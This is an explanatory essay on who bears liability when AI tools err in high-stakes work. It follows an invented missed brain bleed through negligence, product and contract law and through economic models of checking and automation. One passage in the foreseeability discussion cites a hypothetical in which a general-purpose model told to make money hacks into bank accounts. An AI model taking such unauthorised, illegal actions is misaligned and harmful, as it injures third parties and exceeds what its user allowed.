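# Who pays when AI fails in high-stakes work: tort, contract and the cost of rare errors

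## How a legal claim over an AI error works

Liability for AI errors is the private law that decides who bears the loss when an AI system makes an error and someone is injured or loses money. Most of this law is older than the technology. Courts in the United States, England and Wales, and the member states of the European Union use three kinds of claim: negligence, for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken; product liability, for harm caused by a defective product; and contract, for broken promises. Few disputes over AI have reached judgment, so lawyers rely on guidance. The main guidance for England and Wales is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published in July 2026. It does not bind courts, but Whittaker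 notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements.

### A missed bleed and the four parties

Suppose a woman of 74 falls at home and comes to an emergency department with a headache. The hospital scans her head, and AI software checks the scan for bleeding inside the skull. The scan shows a thin layer of blood along the falx, the fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain. The software does not flag it, so the scan stays in the ordinary queue. Two hours later a junior radiologist sees no flag, looks quickly and reports the scan as normal. The hospital sends her home, the bleed grows, and she has permanent brain damage.

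The patient is invented, but the error is common. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial detector from Aidoc alongside normal care in Geneva for three months, without showing its results to the doctors. It missed 53 of 331 bleeds, while the residents on call missed 12. In Stockholm, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three tools on 3,902 head scans from 2022. Regulators had cleared all three for sale in Europe and the United States. The tools caught 61.4%, 63.6% and 90.3% of the 176 bleeds. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, found that commercial systems catch about 90% of bleeds on average.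 Software sometimes misses fewer bleeds than doctors do. On scans taken after stroke treatment, *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* found that the AI missed 4.1% of bleeds and routine radiology reports missed 8.1%. Vendors have presumably improved their products since some of these scans, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of error than to current error rates.

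Four parties matter in the woman's case. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the AI system, which statutes often call the "developer", "provider" or "manufacturer". The hospital is the deploying firm, which uses the system in its own work. The radiologist is the user, the person who operates or supervises the system. The patient is the claimant, the person who was harmed and sues. American courts call the claimant the plaintiff.

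The vendor sells or licenses the software to the hospital, and the hospital employs the radiologist, but the patient has no contract with the vendor. If this is a National Health Service (NHS) hospital in England, she has no contract with the hospital either, because it treats her under a statutory duty and not for a fee. There may also be several companies behind the vendor that have never dealt with the patient. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a diagnostic tool for which one firm trains a general-purpose model, another adapts it to diagnosis, a specialist helps the hospital prepare data for that adaptation, and a software house writes the program around the model.

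An AI system has no legal personality in England and Wales, so it cannot be sued. Under American and EU law, claims are likewise brought against a person or company. The claimant therefore has to trace the error to something a person or company did or failed to do. If the radiologist alone had carelessly misread the scan, the hospital would be vicariously liable, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by a legal person. Whittaker explains that nobody in England and Wales can be vicariously liable for the AI's own failure, only for an employee's careless use of it. The patient's lawyers must therefore look for carelessness in how the vendor built the software, how the hospital chose it, or how the radiologist relied on it.

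### Three routes to compensation

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. The duty does not come from a contract. In the American states, a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). In England and Wales, the hospital clearly owes the patient a duty, and the vendor may owe one too. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) recounts the Legal Statement's example: a vendor that knew or should have known that its scan reader made harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects from a person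 in the defendant's position. To prove causation, an English claimant must normally show on the balance of probabilities that she would have escaped the harm but for the breach, and the harm must have been foreseeable. Fault-based claims in EU member states have a similar core of fault, damage and a causal link between them, according to *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022). Negligence covers bodily injury and property damage, along with the lost earnings and care costs that follow. In England and Wales and in the United States, it covers pure economic loss only in limited circumstances. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.

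Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the defendant was careless. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, and under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 in England and Wales, the producer is strictly liable, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it isn't obvious that one missed bleed makes a tool defective when every tool of this kind misses some. Both laws cover death, injury and damage to property, but not pure economic loss. They were written with tangible goods in mind, so AI software may not count as a product. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product in England and Wales, while a chatbot that a clinician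 consults would not. A new EU directive does include software, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. American product liability varies by state and mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that software there was most often not considered a product unless it formed part of a physical one.

In a contract claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant made her a promise, broke it and thereby caused her loss. She often doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a vendor guaranteed that its tool would catch 95% of bleeds and it catches 85%, the vendor is in breach however hard it tried. Contract also covers financial losses that mostly can't be recovered in negligence, such as the hospital's bill for having people re-read a year of scans. But as a rule only the parties to a contract can sue under it, which makes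 it nearly useless to the patient. The parties can also negotiate how much a claim is worth, for instance by capping what either may recover. In England and Wales, companies along the supply chain are expected to divide losses among themselves mainly by contract, according to the Legal Statement as reported by Whittaker.

In outline, if the hospital is an NHS trust, the patient sues the trust in negligence. The trust owes her a non-delegable duty, one it cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else, so it cannot defend itself by saying that the vendor's tool was faulty. If the trust pays, it can claim against the vendor, either under an indemnity (a promise by one party to cover another's losses or legal liability) or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one party liable for a loss recover a share from another. Clyde & Co set out both options and advise hospitals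 to include the indemnity in the purchase contract.

A claim based on the non-delegable duty can still fail, because the duty is only to take reasonable care. If the hospital bought a well-tested tool and trained its staff, and the radiologist relied on the tool reasonably, the defence will argue that nobody breached a duty. The Law Commission thinks it might be hard to show negligence by a healthcare provider that used the system as intended. The vendor may have been careful too. People who write about AI and tort worry most about this outcome, a "liability gap" in which no person or company is liable. But the Commission points out that plenty of harm that doesn't involve AI also goes uncompensated, and that a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes of imposing liability.

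Many more potential claims fail on causation. The patient has to show that competent care would have found the bleed and that finding it would have made a difference, which it often would not have. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* followed up 11 bleeds that one tool had missed and graded ten of them in a mild category; the patient with the eleventh spent four days under observation and went home without intervention. Most misses of this kind will never lead to a lawsuit, but the occasional one that does, like the one in the invented case, may involve a lifetime of care.

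### What "unpredictable" can mean

A long-tail failure is an error in an unusual situation. Each such situation is rare, and nobody foresaw many of them in detail, but together they recur. The Geneva results illustrate this. Chronic subdural haematomas, which are old collections of blood under the brain's outer membrane, were the only type of bleed in 8 of 2,153 scans, and the software missed 6 of them. It also missed one epidural bleed 4 millimetres across and seven tiny bleeds within the brain tissue. Across all categories, it missed a bleed in about one scan in forty. A hospital with those numbers could be almost certain of some misses every month without knowing which patients they would affect.

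When people call failures like these unpredictable, they conflate three things that matter at different points in a claim: an unpredictable output, an unforeseeable kind of harm, and an untraceable cause.

Almost none of a machine-learning system's errors could have been predicted exactly, because the system derives its behaviour from examples and its developers do not write the rules. Nobody could have said in advance that this tool would fail to flag this scan. Yet Pedrini and colleagues could describe fairly well what the tool tended to miss: small bleeds, bleeds along the falx or the membrane above the cerebellum, and older blood that looks less dense on a scan. Other hospitals had reported similar patterns, and a radiologist who knows them can look harder for such bleeds. A defendant who can show only that the particular error was unpredictable therefore has a weak defence, because the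 type of error may still have been well known.

A defendant has a stronger argument if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm, since negligence in England and Wales and in the United States generally does not extend to unforeseeable harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had designed it to avoid people, it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, and no one can explain why it did so now. The Commission says the harm may well still be foreseeable, because even a very small risk can qualify and the claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. With AI, the Commission writes, "unexpected outcomes are expected". Foreseeability is easier to show for the missed bleed, because the tool is meant to prevent late treatment of bleeds. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a less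 clear case, in which a user tells a general-purpose model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. It is unsettled how much detail a court will require before it calls such harm foreseeable. Foreseeability also does not establish breach, and the robot's makers may escape liability because they took every reasonable precaution.

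An untraceable cause creates a problem of evidence after the event. Järlevi and colleagues had experts review every false alarm in the Stockholm scans. For 17 of them, all from the same tool, the experts found no structure, calcification or image fault that could have triggered the alarm. A missed bleed may be even harder to trace, since the software marks only what it flags. Mandagere distinguishes two reasons for the difficulty. The first is missing records, which someone destroyed or never kept. An English court may then read the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant ought to have kept them, and experts may be able to fill the gap by experiment, for example by running the same scan through the same version of the software. The second is that the model can be opaque even when the records are complete, and there the Legal Statement suggests that courts might loosen the ordinary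 test of causation. The two can overlap, since a vendor may also withhold technical details as trade secrets.

If the cause of the software's error can't be traced, the patient may find it harder to sue the vendor than the radiologist. To win against the radiologist, she needs to show that a competent reader would have seen the blood, which has little to do with the software's inner workings, whereas her claim against the vendor may depend entirely on them.

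### Who knows, who controls, who can pay

The vendor usually knows most about the error rate. Two of the three vendors in the Stockholm study asked for anonymity, citing commercial confidentiality, so a hospital reading the study cannot tell whose product missed more than a third of the bleeds. But even the vendor knows the rate only under the conditions in which it tested. In six studies tabulated by Pedrini and colleagues, the same Aidoc software caught from 68.2% to 92.3% of bleeds. In *Unlimited Liability*, Steep argues that a firm can learn its own error rate only by auditing outputs continuously, and that most firms don't.

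The hospital controls the setting in which the AI is used. In Stockholm, the first human reader, typically a resident, missed 24 bleeds. A specialist who read the scans again within a few days missed 8. Adding the Aidoc tool to the first reader would have cut the misses to 7, assuming, generously, that radiologists correctly dismiss every false alarm. The hospital decides which of these arrangements to pay for, but it cannot change how the software analyzes an image. Buiten and colleagues expect control to move from users to producers as systems become more autonomous, and they think this may justify moving responsibility the same way.

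The party best able to pay may not be the one that knows the tool best or controls its use. A large hospital normally has insurance or state-backed cover, while a young software company may have little of either. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, on who is responsible when an AI agent fails: "Right now it's the health system." The article reports that the American Medical Association wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association is also pressing for laws that would make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. In the case of the missed bleed, the association's principle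 could apply to both the vendor and the hospital, since the vendor knows the tool and the hospital decides how far its staff rely on it.

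## What rare errors do to the economics of automating a task

When a hospital decides whether to buy software that reads scans, possible liability is only one of the things it considers. Economists usually analyse such decisions with a task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and compares the cost of having a person or a machine do each one. The best-known version comes from papers that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published from 2018 onwards. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. For example, software might take over reading head scans while radiologists continue to talk to surgeons and train juniors.

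This model can represent mistakes only as lower productivity. If a machine spoils one part in fifty, the firm has to make about 2% more parts to replace the spoiled ones, so each good part costs about 2% more. This works for parts that an inspector can throw away but badly for head scans, because the hospital acts on a bad reading, and the resulting harm can be thousands of times greater than the price of the reading.

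Exposure scores, which rate how far AI could affect each occupation, leave out mistakes. Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores many later studies use, counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time needed to do it at the same quality. Because this definition holds quality constant, the scores don't account for what happens when quality slips.

### Adding retries, checks and liability

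Some newer models include failure, though often only as lost time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats work as a sequence of steps. Prompting the AI and checking one attempt at a step takes a worker *t* units of time, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. The worker tries again until an attempt succeeds, so the expected time is *t/q*. Considered alone, a step should go to the AI if *t/q* is less than the time a person needs to do it by hand.

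The larger savings come from chains, in which the AI does several steps in a row and the worker checks only the final output. One check then covers the whole chain, but the chain succeeds only if every step does. In the paper's example, three steps would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. A firm that gave each step to whichever did it better would keep the first two for the person and need 35.4 units. Giving the AI all three as a chain takes 15.6, so the firm automates the second step even though the AI fails at it 70% of the time.

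That is sensible if the worker recognises every failure, as the model assumes. But about 74% of attempts at this chain fail, so if the worker wrongly accepted just 2% of the failures, roughly one accepted result in 18 would be bad. Demirer and colleagues also find that people tend to use AI on neighbouring steps in real workflows, as the model predicts, but their data don't show how carefully anyone checked the results.

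*When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should inspect an AI agent's work, likewise treats time as the only cost. It acknowledges this limitation and suggests adding money and risk. Two later papers include the cost of harm. In *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), the cost of automating a task includes expected liability, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation. That cost can rise without any visible change in the system's output, because the same confidence score may correspond to a higher risk of error after conditions change. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) derives a cost-minimising level of automation from the direct cost of automation, the cost of human oversight and the probability that a failure turns into harm. Someone still has to estimate that probability for each use, which is hard when failures are rare.

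*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes closest to a full account of the firm's choice. It separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. Verification costs more when it takes longer to find out whether the result was right. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was a mistake. Experienced people verify faster but charge more. A task can therefore be very cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms may automate it anyway.

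How much a firm spends on checking depends on what Catalini and colleagues call the priced liability wedge, meaning how much of the risk from unchecked work becomes a cost to the firm. The firm raises its checking budget until another dollar of checking saves it only a dollar of expected liability. If the wedge is close to zero, the budget falls to the minimum feasible level. This result assumes little more than that firms minimise their own costs, while the paper's sweeping predictions about the future economy are much more speculative.

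### The corrected condition

For a single task, the corrected condition is that a firm gains from automating if:

**saving > checking cost + (firm's share of harm × expected extra harm)**

Extra harm is the harm expected with the machine minus the harm expected without it. Some American judges make a similar comparison when deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care, but a firm acting in its own financial interest counts only the part of the harm it will pay for.

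In this invented example, a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year and an AI tool saves it $15 on each, or $1.5 million in total. The tool causes two extra harmful misses a year, at $1 million each. The hospital bears 40% of the cost of these misses, because some patients never sue, others can't prove causation and the vendor pays part of some claims. A human check costs $0.8 million a year and prevents 1.5 of the misses on average. A second AI system to check the first costs $0.1 million but prevents only 0.5, because the two systems tend to make the same mistakes.

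| Arrangement ($ million a year) | Saving | Checking cost | Remaining extra harm | Net gain to society | Net gain to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Human check | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second AI system | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The human check is the only arrangement that leaves society better off, but it is the one the hospital likes least. It costs about $533,000 for each miss it prevents. That is worth spending to avoid $1 million of harm, but not for a hospital that would pay only $400,000 of it. The hospital would prefer the human check to no check only if it bore more than about 53% of the harm. The second AI system appeals to the hospital because it is so cheap. Catalini and colleagues warn that when one AI system checks another of similar design, both may miss the same errors and give the firm false confidence.

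These losses are hard to see in ordinary performance figures. Two extra misses in 100,000 scans lower the tool's accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points, but they cost an average of $20 per scan, more than the $15 saving. If the misses occur independently, the hospital will have none in about one year out of seven. A hospital a tenth of the size would have none in about four years out of five, and its managers could easily conclude that the tool was safe.

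*Agentic Data Environments* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work on company databases, describes the same imbalance. Benefits build up gradually over many successes, while a failure such as a deleted database is sudden and hard to reverse. The paper concludes that people evaluating automation focus on the worst case, so systems that are safe only in common cases remain unsuitable for important tasks. This may be true of a firm that expects to bear the whole loss, but a hospital that bears 40% of a loss it rarely sees has reason to give the worst case too little weight.

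The example is also sensitive to how many extra harmful misses the tool causes each year, which nobody would know very precisely. If it caused one a year instead of two, and the human check still caught three quarters of such misses, society would gain $0.5 million without the check and $0.45 million with it, so the check would no longer be worth having. One hospital would need many years of data to tell these two cases apart, especially as radiologists' own misses would be mixed in with the tool's.

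Even a hospital that pays for checking may not get it, because the radiologist decides how hard to look. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. In its illustrative example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. A success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and 14 to the employer's, and a failure subtracts 6 and 12. If the worker can't spot the AI's errors and doing the task herself takes 2 units of effort, the paper's formulas imply that handing it over raises her payoff from 2.5 to 3.1 and cuts the employer's from 6.9 to 4.9.

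This worker judges the AI accurately but has less to lose than her employer. Huang and colleagues also find that a small improvement in the AI can switch a worker from doing every task herself to delegating every task, and that a small difference in two workers' ability to check the AI can produce the same split between them. If real workers behave at all like this, a hospital can't infer much about its radiologists' checking this year from last year's audit, particularly if the vendor has updated the tool.

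### Compared with human error

Radiologists miss bleeds too, so the condition counts only the *extra* harm from using the tool. The size of that harm, and even its sign, depends on the task. The Geneva software missed more bleeds than the residents on call, while on scans taken after stroke treatment, software missed fewer than routine reports did. If the misses were equally serious, extra harm would be negative there, and rare errors would be a reason to automate. But the condition depends on injuries, which are much rarer than missed bleeds, and neither comparison measured them.

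For many professions, human error rates are harder to find than AI error rates. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of two legal research products, in which Lexis+ AI gave hallucinated answers 17% of the time and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research 33%. Both products have presumably changed since. To use such figures in the condition, a law firm would also need to know how often its lawyers make errors without the tools, and how many of the tools' errors they catch before a client or a court relies on them.

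A fair comparison is between the whole arrangement with the tool and the whole arrangement without it. Measuring the person and the machine separately and combining the results misses the tool's effect on the person's judgment. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 experiment on reading mammograms, in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The invented hospital's check prevents three quarters of the extra misses. If the checkers deferred to the software and prevented fewer than 40%, the check would cost more than the harm it avoided, and the hospital would be right to skip it even from society's point of view.

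The condition also assumes that the hospital bears the same share of harm whoever makes the error. This may be false in England and Wales, where vicarious liability does not extend to the software's own failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital has five harmful misses a year at $1 million each, with or without the tool, but bears 60% of the harm when radiologists make the errors and 40% when software does. Automating would save the hospital $1 million a year in liability without making patients any safer. The size of this effect will depend on how readily courts find that the hospital itself was careless in choosing or supervising the tool.

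### Models of vendor care and user checking

If the hospital had to bear all the harm, it would choose the human check in the invented example. But the vendor would then bear none, even though it has more influence than the hospital over how many misses occur. Several economic models of this trade-off reach different conclusions, mainly because their assumptions about what the buyer knows differ.

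*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a vendor selling an AI tool to an expert, such as a physician. The vendor privately decides how much to invest in accuracy and sets a price. The expert sees the price but not the accuracy. She decides whether to buy the tool, whether to pay for an imperfect check of its recommendation, and whether to go ahead with a risky option, such as surgery, that may harm a third party. If harm occurs, her reputation also suffers some damage, whoever pays the compensation. The paper calls this her reputational concern, and it includes how much she cares about the patient.

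If the expert is liable, she checks the tool and acts as would be best for society, given the tool's accuracy. But the vendor then invests nothing beyond the freely available state of the art, because it doesn't pay for the harm and buyers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. If the vendor is liable whenever the expert follows the tool's favourable recommendation, it invests, but the expert's incentives are wrong. She follows every favourable recommendation without checking if she has little reputation at stake, but if she has a lot at stake, she may check too much or refuse to use a tool that would have been worth using. She refuses even though the vendor would pay the damages, because she knows that she won't have enough incentive to check the tool and that a bad outcome will still hurt her reputation.

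Expert liability can do better than vendor liability only when checking is worthwhile and the tool's baseline accuracy is in a middle range. Below that range, nobody uses the tool under either rule. Above it, the tool is good enough that nobody checks, so all that matters is whether the vendor keeps improving it, and vendor liability does better. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the formulas imply that expert liability does better when the baseline tool is right between about 57% and 83% of the time, and vendor liability does better above that. Those numbers don't describe any real product, but they illustrate how the argument for making vendors liable gets stronger as tools improve. Part of the reason is that checking a better tool catches fewer errors, as in the invented hospital, where the human check stopped being worthwhile once the tool caused only one extra miss a year.

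De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the vendor is liable only if the expert checked. For tools of middling accuracy, this can preserve both parties' incentives. But a court would have to verify that the check took place, and some experts would check only to avoid liability. Once the tool is so accurate that experts stop checking, the vendor escapes liability and has no reason to improve the tool further.

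All of this depends heavily on buyers being unable to see how accurate a tool is. If they could, the vendor could charge more for a better tool, and expert liability would give both sides the right incentives. Buyers of radiology software do seem to be unable to see accuracy, given that the vendors in the Stockholm study are anonymous. Disclosing performance data, as the American Medical Association wants, might therefore partly substitute for vendor liability. The model also assumes that both parties can pay whatever they owe.

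*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) starts with a user who responds to a tool's actual accuracy but may overrate it. A vendor with no competitors chooses the tool's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy a prediction, such as whether a patient has a disease, and how much effort to put into judging whether treatment would help if the prediction is right. A policymaker chooses what share of any harm the vendor and the user each pay for. If the user judges the tool's accuracy correctly, she should pay for all of the harm. The vendor still has good reason to invest in accuracy, because a more accurate tool lowers the user's expected damages and she will pay more for it.

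A user who overrates the tool puts in too little effort. Her misjudgment also distorts how much the vendor invests in accuracy. The vendor invests too much if her confidence rises faster than the tool's real accuracy, because she overpays for each improvement, and too little if her confidence rises more slowly. Shifting some liability to the vendor can help, but not always. The user then has less to lose, so she puts in even less effort. But the vendor may also make a somewhat less accurate tool, and she may then take more care. Whether the shift is worthwhile depends on which effect is larger, so a policymaker would need to know how much users overrate the tool and how their confidence changes as it improves. The mammogram experiment suggests that novices can defer to software a great deal, but it can't show how their confidence changes as the software improves.

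*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a vendor that chooses how many situations its AI can handle alone, and users who become less attentive as that number grows. The paper's worked example compares a system that needs human intervention 60% of the time with one that needs it 20% of the time. The more autonomous system causes more expected harm per intervention, 30 units against 20, because the user is less attentive. Its total social cost is still slightly lower, at 39 against 41, and both are below the cost of 50 with no AI.

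Without liability, the vendor in the example earns 11 from the less autonomous system and 7 from the better one, so it sells the worse product. If it must pay for all the harm, it loses 1 on the less autonomous system and earns 1 on the better one. It can earn 2, however, by raising the price and selling only to the 75% of users who understand their own inattention, which leaves the other 25% without a system that would have reduced their accidents. The example assumes a vendor with no competitors and AI that is safer overall than the people using it.

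These models mostly compare rules under which someone pays regardless of fault. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022), a first version of their work on automation bias, found that a negligence rule, under which the vendor pays only if its tool falls below a required level of accuracy, would generally do better. By 2025 Obidzinski and Oytana were more doubtful, because a policymaker may not know what level to require and vendors may not be able to predict how courts will interpret a vague standard. A minimum standard also doesn't stop a vendor from investing too much. And a court would have to work out how much the vendor had invested in accuracy, which they expect to be expensive, particularly for deep-learning systems whose predictions even their makers can't fully explain.

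## Negligence when a failure could not be predicted in detail

To decide whether a defendant was negligent, a court has to say how much care was enough. The best-known American answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk, and the employee who should have been looking after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden *B* of a precaution, here keeping someone aboard, with the probability *P* of an accident multiplied by the loss *L* it would cause. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if:

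**B < P × L**

Hand thought the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear part of its own loss.

For the invented hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year, a human check costs $0.8 million (*B*) and prevents $1.5 million of harm (*P × L*), so leaving it out is careless. The hospital would still be careless if it bought the second AI system instead, even though that system also costs less than the harm it prevents. A claimant can point to any reasonable precaution the hospital left out, and replacing the second system with a human check would cost another $0.7 million a year and prevent another $1 million of harm.

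Because the formula counts all of the harm, it requires more care than a hospital that pays for only 40% of the harm would choose. Negligence law also gives the hospital a reason to be careful, since a careful defendant normally owes nothing for the errors that remain. If the hospital paid nothing for misses that got past a proper human check, its gain from the check would rise from $0.5 million to $0.7 million, the same as its gain from no check. But it would still gain $0.8 million from the second AI system, because it avoids paying for 60% of the harm even when it has been careless. The hospital could therefore still gain more by being careless, even if a court applied the formula perfectly.

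Few courts do this arithmetic. American judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes an influential summary of American case law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, part of that summary, treats likelihood, severity and burden as the main factors to weigh. English judges weigh much the same factors. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club had not been negligent towards a woman hit by a ball in the street, because batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years. When the defendant is a professional, courts also give great weight to accepted practice in the profession.

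### When nobody knows the error rate

A hospital's defence that it could not apply the formula because nobody knew *P* is weaker than it sounds, even though *P* is often unknown for rare errors. Suppose the hospital thinks the tool is equally likely to cause one or two extra harmful misses a year. A human check that prevents three quarters of them averts $1.125 million of harm a year on average, which is more than the check costs. Skipping the check is also the more expensive mistake, because it loses $700,000 a year if the true figure is two, while checking loses only $50,000 a year if it is one.

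One year without a harmful miss isn't enough to justify dropping the check. At 95% confidence, it rules out only rates above three a year. The check is worth its cost if the rate is above about 1.07 a year, so the hospital would need nearly three clean years before its record supported dropping the check. This assumes that the vendor doesn't update the tool during that time and that somebody notices every harmful miss.

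Real uncertainty hurts the claimant when the evidence can't support even a rough range, because she has to prove that the defendant was careless. Her best reply is that the defendant should have found out. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known, and testing, like any other precaution, has a cost and a benefit. Other hospitals could copy the Geneva team's silent trial before relying on a tool. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view in its Legal Statement on the law of England and Wales. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to investigate an AI system properly is likely to be in breach, particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested provider.

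A firm that doesn't test may still be negligent even if other firms don't test either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Monitoring a tool after it goes into use weakens the defence further. Each logged incident is evidence of *P* and of what the firm knew, so a firm could be tempted not to monitor. A&O Shearman notice a related problem in the Legal Statement, which suggests that a vendor who issues safety updates is more likely to have taken on a duty of care to the people those safety problems could hurt. They call this surprising but expect other pressures to outweigh any incentive to withhold fixes, since withholding one makes an accident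 more likely and may breach a duty the vendor owed anyway. English courts may read a claimant's evidence generously when records are missing, but this may do little to deter a firm that had a plausible reason for never collecting them.

### The kind of harm and the path to it

Courts consider foreseeability twice in a negligence claim, first to decide whether the defendant was careless to ignore a risk and then to limit the harm that a careless defendant must pay for. Defendants in AI cases are likely to dispute foreseeability at both points, so the outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm.

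The leading English authority is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), which the Privy Council decided on appeal from Australia. A ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council held that they were not liable for the fire, even though they could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf.

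Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords limited that argument. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The Lords held the defendant liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. *Hughes* was a Scottish case, but English courts follow it.

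It can be hard to tell a different kind of accident from a different path to the same kind. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker let a cover slip into a vat of very hot liquid. The cover reacted chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. A splash was foreseeable, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim. The outcome can also depend on the evidence. When the owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire sued separately, they won in 1966 because this time the Privy Council accepted that the engineer on the leaking ship should have recognised a small risk of fire. Since stopping the leak would have cost nothing, even a small risk was enough to make the failure to stop it negligent.

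In the United States, the *Restatement (Third)* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Its standard illustration is a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. The hunter is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if she drops the gun on someone's foot, because the risk of her dropping it isn't what made it careless to give her a loaded gun. This test ties foreseeability to breach, since the court asks whether the harm came from a risk the defendant should have guarded against.

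### Does AI defeat foreseeability?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that AI strains the chain of foreseeability, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a language model will produce and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. If courts required either to foresee the specific mechanism, claimants would almost always lose. *Hughes* suggests they don't, and Yao accepts that failures can be foreseeable as a class. The remaining objection is that foreseeability at this level may show that everyone involved owed some duty of care, but it does not help a court divide the fault among them.

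Selbst (2020) makes a different argument in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, about the doctors, financial advisers and others who act on an AI system's recommendations. Many of these tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot see, so the user often can't tell whether a surprising recommendation is a mistake or a real insight. Negligence law does not hold people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. Selbst therefore expects AI to reduce the number of injuries but leave those it does injure less able to recover damages. Courts usually adapt to a new technology as they learn what reasonable people do with it. Selbst doubts they will adapt to AI fast enough, because vendors are secretive, the technology changes quickly, and experience in one setting may not carry over to another.

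In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that scholars have exaggerated how disruptive AI is. Tort law already deals with products whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and with medical treatments whose effect on a particular patient is uncertain. Herbosch would refine the existing rules, mainly for very complex systems and for systems that mostly benefit people other than those who pay for them.

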